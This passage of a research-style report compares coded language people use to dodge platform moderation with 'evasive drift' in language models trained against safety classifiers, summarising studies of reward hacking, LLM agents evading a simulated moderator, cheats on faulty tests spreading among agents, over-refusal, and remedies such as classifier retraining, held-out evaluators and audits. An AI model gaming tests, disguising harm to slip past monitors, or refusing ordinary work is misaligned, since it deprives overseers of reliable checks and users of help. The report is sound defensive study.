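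Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training copies of one base model with different penalties for overt bias and measuring covert bias throughout. If suppression is incomplete, covert bias should stay near its starting level whatever the penalty. If training selects for concealment, covert bias should rise as the penalty gets stronger. In that case, if raters then began to penalise unequal treatment of dialects, bias should also grow in response to some other cue, such as an applicant's address.

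## Where does the comparison between people and trained models hold, and where does it fail?

Moderated communities and models trained against a classifier both produce text that is screened by a filter with blind spots. The other conditions for evasive drift differ. Some of these differences make evasion less likely in a trained model than among people, while others would make it faster and more accurate once it began.

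### What people want and what training rewards

Someone who writes a coded insult usually already wanted to insult the target. In training, a reward has to replace that motive, and it would most likely come from a second scorer that favours helpful answers.

A reward for harm that gets past the classifier would apply mainly to prompts that ask for harm, whereas a person with a grudge can bring that grudge into any conversation. Hidden harm in a trained model may therefore appear mostly in responses to a few kinds of prompts, and a safety test that leaves those prompts out would miss it.

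A model can also earn this reward with harmless content. If a classifier wrongly flags answers about contraception and another scorer rewards them, the model gets a higher total reward by rewording them to avoid the flag, much as sex educators do on TikTok. Odd wording after training therefore does not by itself show that a model is hiding harmful content.

People can also leave a platform or keep quiet. A model in training has to write something for every prompt, so the closest it can come to keeping quiet is to refuse. When Alibaba's developers rewarded safety alone, their model refused almost everything. They then penalised refusals, which makes a chatbot more useful but also removes the easiest way to satisfy the classifier. The model then has to find harmless answers that are still helpful, or harmful ones that the classifier doesn't flag.

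### Codes and their readers

Instagram users had to invent new spellings for restricted tags. A language model's training data already contains many such codes, often with explanations, so we expect a model trained against a classifier to use familiar codes and vague wording before it develops new vocabulary.

We would also expect a model to use fewer disguises than people do. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers tends to drop correct strategies that are hard and specific to one field in favour of easier ones. If disguises follow the same pattern, a model would settle on a few that work. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model with the weakest KL penalty began every answer with the same words. A person reading a sample of answers could quickly notice such a habit, even if the classifier never flagged it.

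People also have to use codes that their readers can understand. According to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle disguises words on TikTok with symbols, numbers and asterisks. The broadcaster, which works in 32 languages, avoids substitute words because these can be specific to one language, culture or group.

A chatbot also writes for strangers, but they have just asked it a question, so they know what the answer is about. This gives them much of the common ground that a reader of a public post may lack. An answer can be clear to them even if it never names its subject. A classifier that scores the answer without seeing the question has less context.

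A false answer, like those that Cundy and Gleave rewarded, needs no decoding at all.

### Guesses and scores

The digital-rights group EFF compares online creators to employees whose boss docks their pay every week for breaking hundreds of secret rules.

Learning from such feedback is slow. Suppose a platform removes 10% of posts containing a plain word and 2% of those containing its coded version. A creator would need roughly 140 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one post a day, that takes about nine months, and the filter may have changed by then.

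A training run that scores 16 answers to each question has more than 280 scores after 18 questions. If only 1% of the answers are coded, collecting 140 coded ones takes about 14,000 answers, or 875 questions, which is modest for a training run. Training also uses the classifier's actual verdict on every answer, while a creator may not know why a video disappeared. People can keep using ineffective disguises for years. Training is less likely to preserve them, although a useless habit can persist if it happens to accompany a useful one.

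Platforms can also filter content without users learning much about the filter. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that filtering did not change behaviour in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. This matches the finding that hiding comments on Facebook had no significant effect on the people who wrote them. A developer who uses a classifier as a reward, however, can't hide its verdicts from the model, because the model is trained on them.

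### Filters that change and filters that don't

Platforms keep updating their filters. BBC News points out that users also shape a platform's algorithm without meaning to, even when their beliefs about it are wrong.

A reward classifier may stay the same for a whole training run, as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector did. A model that finds one blind spot can then keep earning reward by exploiting it, and never needs a second way to evade the classifier. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor useful early in training may later fail to detect cheating.

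The developer has one advantage over a platform. If a training run goes wrong, the developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before the problem appeared, whereas a platform can't return its users to the way they used to write.

| Condition | People under moderation | Model in training | What to expect from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to produce harm | Many already have one | Some reward must favour it | Little evasive drift without such a reward |
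| Other ways to satisfy the filter | Leave or keep quiet | Refuse or answer harmlessly | More drift if refusals are penalised |
| Blind spots | Yes | Yes | Drift is possible, as it is among people |
| Supply of codes | Users invent and teach them | Learned from human text | Familiar codes and vague wording, in few forms |
| Readers | Must know or guess the code | Know the question, and may not notice a lie | Indirect or misleading answers more often than private codes |
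| Feedback | Sparse, late and hard to interpret | A score for every answer | A quicker and closer fit to the classifier's real errors |
| Updates to the filter | Frequent, partly in response to users | Sometimes none during a run | A single disguise can keep working |

The first row probably matters most. If training doesn't reward harm, good feedback helps the model become harmless as efficiently as it would otherwise help the model evade the classifier. When harm is rewarded, the last two rows suggest that a model could exploit a weak classifier more thoroughly than most human communities do. These are predictions from separate bodies of evidence, since no study described here put people and a model in training under the same filter.

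### Language models under a simulated moderator

Two simulations come closer to a direct comparison by replacing the people in a moderated community with language models. The first, *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), had agents run on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other under moderation. Each message was checked for keywords, and GPT-3.5 then judged the messages that passed.

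The researchers told the agents to convey particular information without the moderator noticing. In one scenario, two agents had to tell each other a number between 1 and 100 while the moderator banned all talk of numbers. In another, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal pet sale. When the moderator detected a violation, it stopped the conversation and explained which words had broken the rule and why. The agents used these explanations to write new instructions for themselves for the next round. If a conversation reached its end, the researchers asked each agent what it had understood.

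The agents got better at both evading the moderator and understanding each other. In the number game, GPT-4 lasted as long by round 7 as GPT-3.5 did by round 17. In the pet trade, GPT-4 could avoid the moderator fairly reliably after about 10 rounds and GPT-3.5 after about 25. The seller's details often got through even when the buyer's request did not. The moderator screened for talk of pets, so the seller could give a time and a place with little disguise.

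A third scenario was a forum where four agents discussed the release of treated nuclear wastewater and a moderator removed forbidden posts. In the first round, the GPT-4 agents needed 27 attempts to get ten replies past the moderator, and the GPT-3.5 agents needed 102. After ten rounds of adaptation, the averages were about 12 and 27. By then the GPT-4 agents had moved to figurative language, while the GPT-3.5 agents still wrote literally but avoided naming the subject.

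Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, replaced the rewriting of instructions with a genetic algorithm. Each agent kept a pool of up to 20 written strategies for avoiding the moderator. The program sometimes combined two strategies, often added new ones based on recent violations, and dropped the least successful when the pool was full. It favoured strategies with a high value of

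S/n + c · √(ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has used a strategy, S is how often it succeeded, T is the total number of uses of all strategies, and c sets the size of the second term. That term is a bonus for strategies the agent has rarely tried. With c = 1 and T = 200, a strategy that worked 30 times out of 50 gets 0.93, while one that worked once in four attempts gets 1.40.

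Ordinary reinforcement learning usually has no such bonus, so the simulation may find unusual disguises more readily than training would.

The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each condition, with four different models as participants and GPT-4o-mini as the moderator. Each round was a conversation of up to five turns about either a four-digit password or a pet sale. Evasion and accuracy again tended to rise, with large fluctuations, but accuracy stayed low for passwords. GPT-4o avoided interruption best overall, averaging a total of 136 turns in the pet trade and 84 in the password game. If these totals cover all 50 rounds, the maximum was 250, so the moderator was still cutting many conversations short.

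Qwen-turbo used the most varied words in the password game but completed the fewest turns, so a varied vocabulary was not enough to do well. The genetic algorithm started slightly behind the older method, which replaced all the strategies at once, but did better in the long run, especially after round 35. Keeping several partly successful strategies seems to have worked better than starting again after each failure.

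Forty people then rated a sample of GPT-4o's successful conversations in Chinese. Average scores on most measures, including how easily readers grasped the hidden meaning, were at least 3.4 out of 5. These scores may be too high, because the raters knew the conversations came from a moderated setting, and they rated their own understanding but were not tested on it.

The agents mostly used analogies and hints and rarely produced anything like a true code word, which fits the expectation that models draw on familiar kinds of indirectness. Cai and colleagues suggest that human feedback had made the models' language too conventional, and that models invent less when their training text has few examples of a subculture's codes. The agents also talked privately in pairs, so a new word had no wider community to spread through. The 2025 study includes no statistical tests, which makes the smaller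 differences between models hard to interpret.

Both simulations show that language models can find indirect wording that gets past a particular moderator and that another model partly understands. They can't show that training creates the goal of doing so, because the researchers supplied that goal in the instructions. The agents learned through notes and lists of strategies, and their weights never changed. They were also helped by a moderator that explained its decisions. Neither TikTok's users nor a model trained on a numerical score is likely to get such explanations. The moderator did not adapt to the agents.

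Experiments in which nobody tells the model to exploit anything provide better evidence on motive. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models by reinforcement learning in four games, each with an unmentioned loophole. The loopholes involved rules that applied only in certain contexts, misleading performance measures, rewards that the model could tamper with, and self-assessment. The models often learned to exploit them for reward. This shows that an incentive can lead models to exploit loopholes without being told to. However, the loopholes themselves supplied that incentive, and a harm classifier alone does not supply one.

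### Cheating that spreads between agents

Coded language spreads among people because they see others use it. Language models can also pick up ways around a check from each other, without human users or further training. The clearest evidence is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

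Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agents to report any task they could not complete. The check therefore produced a false positive when it rejected honest work and had a blind spot that let cheating pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

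When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents seem to have cheated both because they took the label as permission and because the cheat showed them a method that worked. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label had an effect, but most agents still copied the cheat after seeing that it had been penalised.

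Cheating also spread when a competent reviewer rejected it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The rejected code stayed visible, whereas Facebook removed the comments it rejected. After Facebook deleted a comment from a short thread, other people in the thread broke the rules less. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would have a similar effect.

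The largest experiment placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Whether cheating spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, which accounted for a third of all submissions, no other agent copied the planted cheater.

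Whether a model copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for related models or other settings. Vaid notes that in another study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), trained two agents to cheat, then showed their code to agents based on 14 other models. The code came from other tasks or earlier interactions, so these agents could not just copy the solution to their current task. Cheats from openly available models still spread to leading commercial ones. The form of the cheat seems to have mattered. Some cheats looked like ordinary, reusable test files and others like commands unrelated to the task, and a cheat, like a coded word, may spread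 further if it looks normal.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged an existing tendency more than they created one.

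In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating largely ended with the conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Among agents that had not seen one, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A community's codes can survive after the people who coined them leave, but these agents kept nothing once the context was gone. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or a later model's training data.

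## What keeps a classifier useful once a model is trained against it?

Evasive drift happens only when training rewards harmful answers, the classifier misses some kinds of harmful answer, the model produces some coded answers that training can select, and the model is optimised hard against a classifier that doesn't change. A developer can try to weaken any of these conditions. The most familiar remedy is to retrain the classifier, as platforms already do.

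### How much retraining helps

Suppose that recall starts at R₀ and declines at a constant rate λ, so that after t months it is R₀e^(−λt). If the developer retrains the classifier every T months and restores recall to R₀ each time, average recall is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ R₀e^(−λt) dt = R₀ (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

The table uses invented values: R₀ = 0.90 and λ = 0.05, a loss of about 5% a month.

| Time between updates | Average recall | Recall just before an update |
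|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 12 months | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Updating the classifier monthly instead of every six months reduces the share of harm it misses from 22% to 12%, but takes six times as many rounds of labelling. Even constant updates can't raise recall above 0.90, so a blind spot present from the start remains. Training on new examples of coded harm can also add false positives if the code is an ordinary word such as "accountant".

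A classifier that is up to date when a training run begins could be nearly useless before the run ends, so the developer should track its decline in training steps instead of months. If recall on the model's harmful answers fell by 5% every ten steps, it would average 29% over a 600-step run in which the classifier was not updated. In Cundy and Gleave's run with the weaker lie detector, recall fell from 57% to almost nothing.

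### Paying people to fool the classifier

Retraining works only if someone has found and labelled examples of what the classifier misses. In adversarial data collection, people search for those examples. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote texts to trick a hate-speech classifier while they watched its output. After each of four rounds, the researchers added the new texts to the training data and trained the next classifier. From the second round on, half of the texts were slightly edited versions of other texts, changed from hateful to harmless or the reverse.

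The share of texts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The annotators were also getting better, so these figures may understate the classifier's improvement. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test texts, rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth. HateCheck was not fully independent, because in the second round the researchers had suggested tricks that exploit similar weaknesses.

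The second classifier wrongly flagged 33% of HateCheck's harmless texts, more than the first had, but the fourth flagged 7%. In the last round, subtle hostility still fooled the classifier 44.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% for threats. Twenty annotators, paid £16 an hour, worked over four months, and experts settled disputed labels.

These gains did not carry over to changing language. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested classifiers from the four rounds on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, the first had an average F1 of 0.60 and the later ones had 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59. Replacing an older word with a newly coined one also changed the later classifiers' labels more often, in 5.0% to 6.5% of sentence pairs, compared with 3.5% for the first.

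We can estimate error rates from the published scores as we did for GPT-4o. On the 2022 posts, the fourth classifier caught about 30% of the hateful ones, up from about 23% for the first, but it also wrongly flagged 14% of the others, up from 7%. The extra rounds seem to have made the classifier more likely to flag posts in general, without making it much better at telling hateful posts from the rest.

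Annotators can only attack a classifier with words and topics they know, so their work reduces what the classifier misses now more than what it will miss next year. This limit may matter less for a model trained against the classifier, because the model probably draws on codes already in its training text, but nobody has tested that.

A program can also attack the classifier. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues' *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model searches for answers that exploit weaknesses in a fixed reward model, while another learns to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity. This saves human labour, but the search may miss disguises that people would think of.

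### Changing the reward during training

A developer can also update the reward model on the answers that the language model has just learned to write, so training no longer optimises against a fixed target. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a small language model. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model stood in for human labellers and a smaller one supplied the reward, but here the smaller one learned from the language model's newest answers in each round.

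In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the large model's score below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. The gains faded after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

The best results came from restarting from the original language model every round and keeping all the earlier comparisons, which makes each round take more compute than the last. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Restarting also helps against evasive drift, because it makes coded answers rare again.

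*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from retraining. Its models wrote short stories or replies to counselling patients. When they were trained with the reward model alone, about 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

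For the counselling task, the researchers then added about 15,000 comparisons to the reward model's original 30,000. Each new comparison paired a reply that had a known bad habit with one that had none. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a fixed test (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and the language model still exploited it, mostly in new ways. The added comparisons covered only habits the researchers had already found, whereas Wolf and colleagues collected fresh judgements in every round. The nearly unchanged test score supports the argument in *EvoRS* (2026) that developers should check a reward on answers produced during training as well as on a fixed test set.

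Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that changed during the run. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers, looked for habits that seemed to raise the reward model's scores, and could add a penalty to a list. A smaller model checked every answer against the list. After 200 steps, the counselling model scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 without the penalties.

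The method might catch a model that keeps using the same disguise, as long as the model writing the penalties detects it. It would miss any harm that the penalty-writing model can't detect. It also penalises some harmless answers, since nothing is wrong with a single reply that begins with "Okay".

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a way to vary the reward that takes less compute. They had a language model judge answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to each prompt. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria. On science questions, a stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak when they ignored about half the criteria, compared with 22 points when they used them all.

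None of these experiments measured hidden harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a language model and a reward model that adapt to each other may converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. This seems most likely when no outside judgements enter the process. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from the language model's current answers without new human labels. If such a reward model already rates a harmful answer highly, there is no obvious way for this training to correct the error.

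### An evaluator that never supplies the reward

A developer can keep a second evaluator out of training and use it only to measure the results. This can help the developer decide when to stop optimising, although all the conditions for evasive drift remain. Yang and colleagues graded their models every 20 steps with a judge that cost 20 times as much as the one supplying the reward. On medical questions, the cheaper judge's score rose to 72%. The more expensive judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, so the version from that step was better than the final one.

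*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked a training judge's decisions against a panel of three leading models from different companies. Each check took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The stronger judge therefore prevented most of the exploitation, but it was much more expensive to run.

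A separate evaluator can miss the same kinds of harmful answers as the classifier. In the invented record of 10,000 answers, an evaluator with the classifier's detection rates would have found 80 harmful answers before training and 8 after evasive drift. Its count would have fallen by 90%, while the actual number of harmful answers fell by 60%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of such overlap. The weak training judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only one of two requirements. The researchers do not rule out that the panel shared some of these faults.

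Evaluators can also share a flaw in their instructions. The panel of three models preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 86% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. A developer should therefore vary the evaluator's instructions as well as the underlying model.

### Reading a sample of what passed

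People can look for a blind spot directly by reading a random sample of the answers that the classifier passed. In the same invented record, the classifier passed 9,972 answers after evasive drift, and 32 of them were harmful. A reader would need to read about 930 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one, which would take about 47 hours at three minutes per answer.

If training had removed 90% of both plain and coded harm, only about 2 harmful answers would have passed. A sample of 930 would then probably contain none, compared with an average of 3 under evasive drift. An audit of this size could detect evasive drift, but it would give only a rough estimate of how much harm remained.

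The developer can save time by sampling from prompts that ask for something harmful. If these made up a tenth of all prompts and produced all of the harm, about 90 answers would give the same chance of seeing one case. But this sample would miss any harm in replies to ordinary questions.

An audit shrinks the blind spot only if the developer retrains the classifier on the labelled answers. The people reading the answers also need enough time and something to check them against, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved most of the wrong answers to reading questions after the model was trained. No study described here has tested whether regular audits prevent evasive drift.

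### Making the safe answer worth more

The remaining approach is to reduce the payoff for harm without teaching the model to refuse almost everything, as Alibaba's safety-only reward did. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tries to make a safe answer rewarding in itself. The reward is

r = h × s,

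where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. If the scorer recognises a serious violation, s is 0 and helpfulness earns nothing. A reply that declines the dangerous part of a request can still get a high h by offering general information or a safer alternative.

The product still rewards harm that the safety scorer misses. As an invented example, suppose a harmful coded answer is fully helpful and gets s = 1 by mistake, so its reward is 1. A bare refusal gets 0.1, and a useful safe alternative gets 0.6. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 8,100 relative to the refusal, but by only about 55 relative to the useful alternative. A better safe answer can therefore weaken the incentive to give the harmful one, even though the scorer still misses it.

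OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. On the malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. When it broke the rules, the harm was usually less severe than the other model's.

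These results came from an automatic grader, which could have missed the same harm as the safety scorer. People, mostly unfamiliar with OpenAI's rules, then compared the two models' answers to 2,000 randomly chosen prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. This makes it less likely that the improvement existed only in the grader's scores.

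Rewarding useful answers does not always keep a model from becoming too cautious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety judge that scored responses to both harmful and harmless requests. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3%, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage restored most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals.

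Rubrics can make it easier to see which behaviour a reward encourages. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria and estimated weights for those that mattered in their tests. They found that one model's reward put a positive weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Penalising sycophancy made the trained model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. But when they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, all three models they trained became both more helpful and more harmful. A rubric lets a developer balance helpfulness against harm more deliberately, but it doesn't remove the conflict between them.

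A rubric also doesn't measure whatever its writers left out. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. Models trained on these rubrics wrote answers that were more complete but also longer and less accurate. Gaebler and colleagues may not have seen the full effect of such gaps, because they trained their models on the best answers chosen from fixed sets rather than having them search for high-scoring answers by trial and error.
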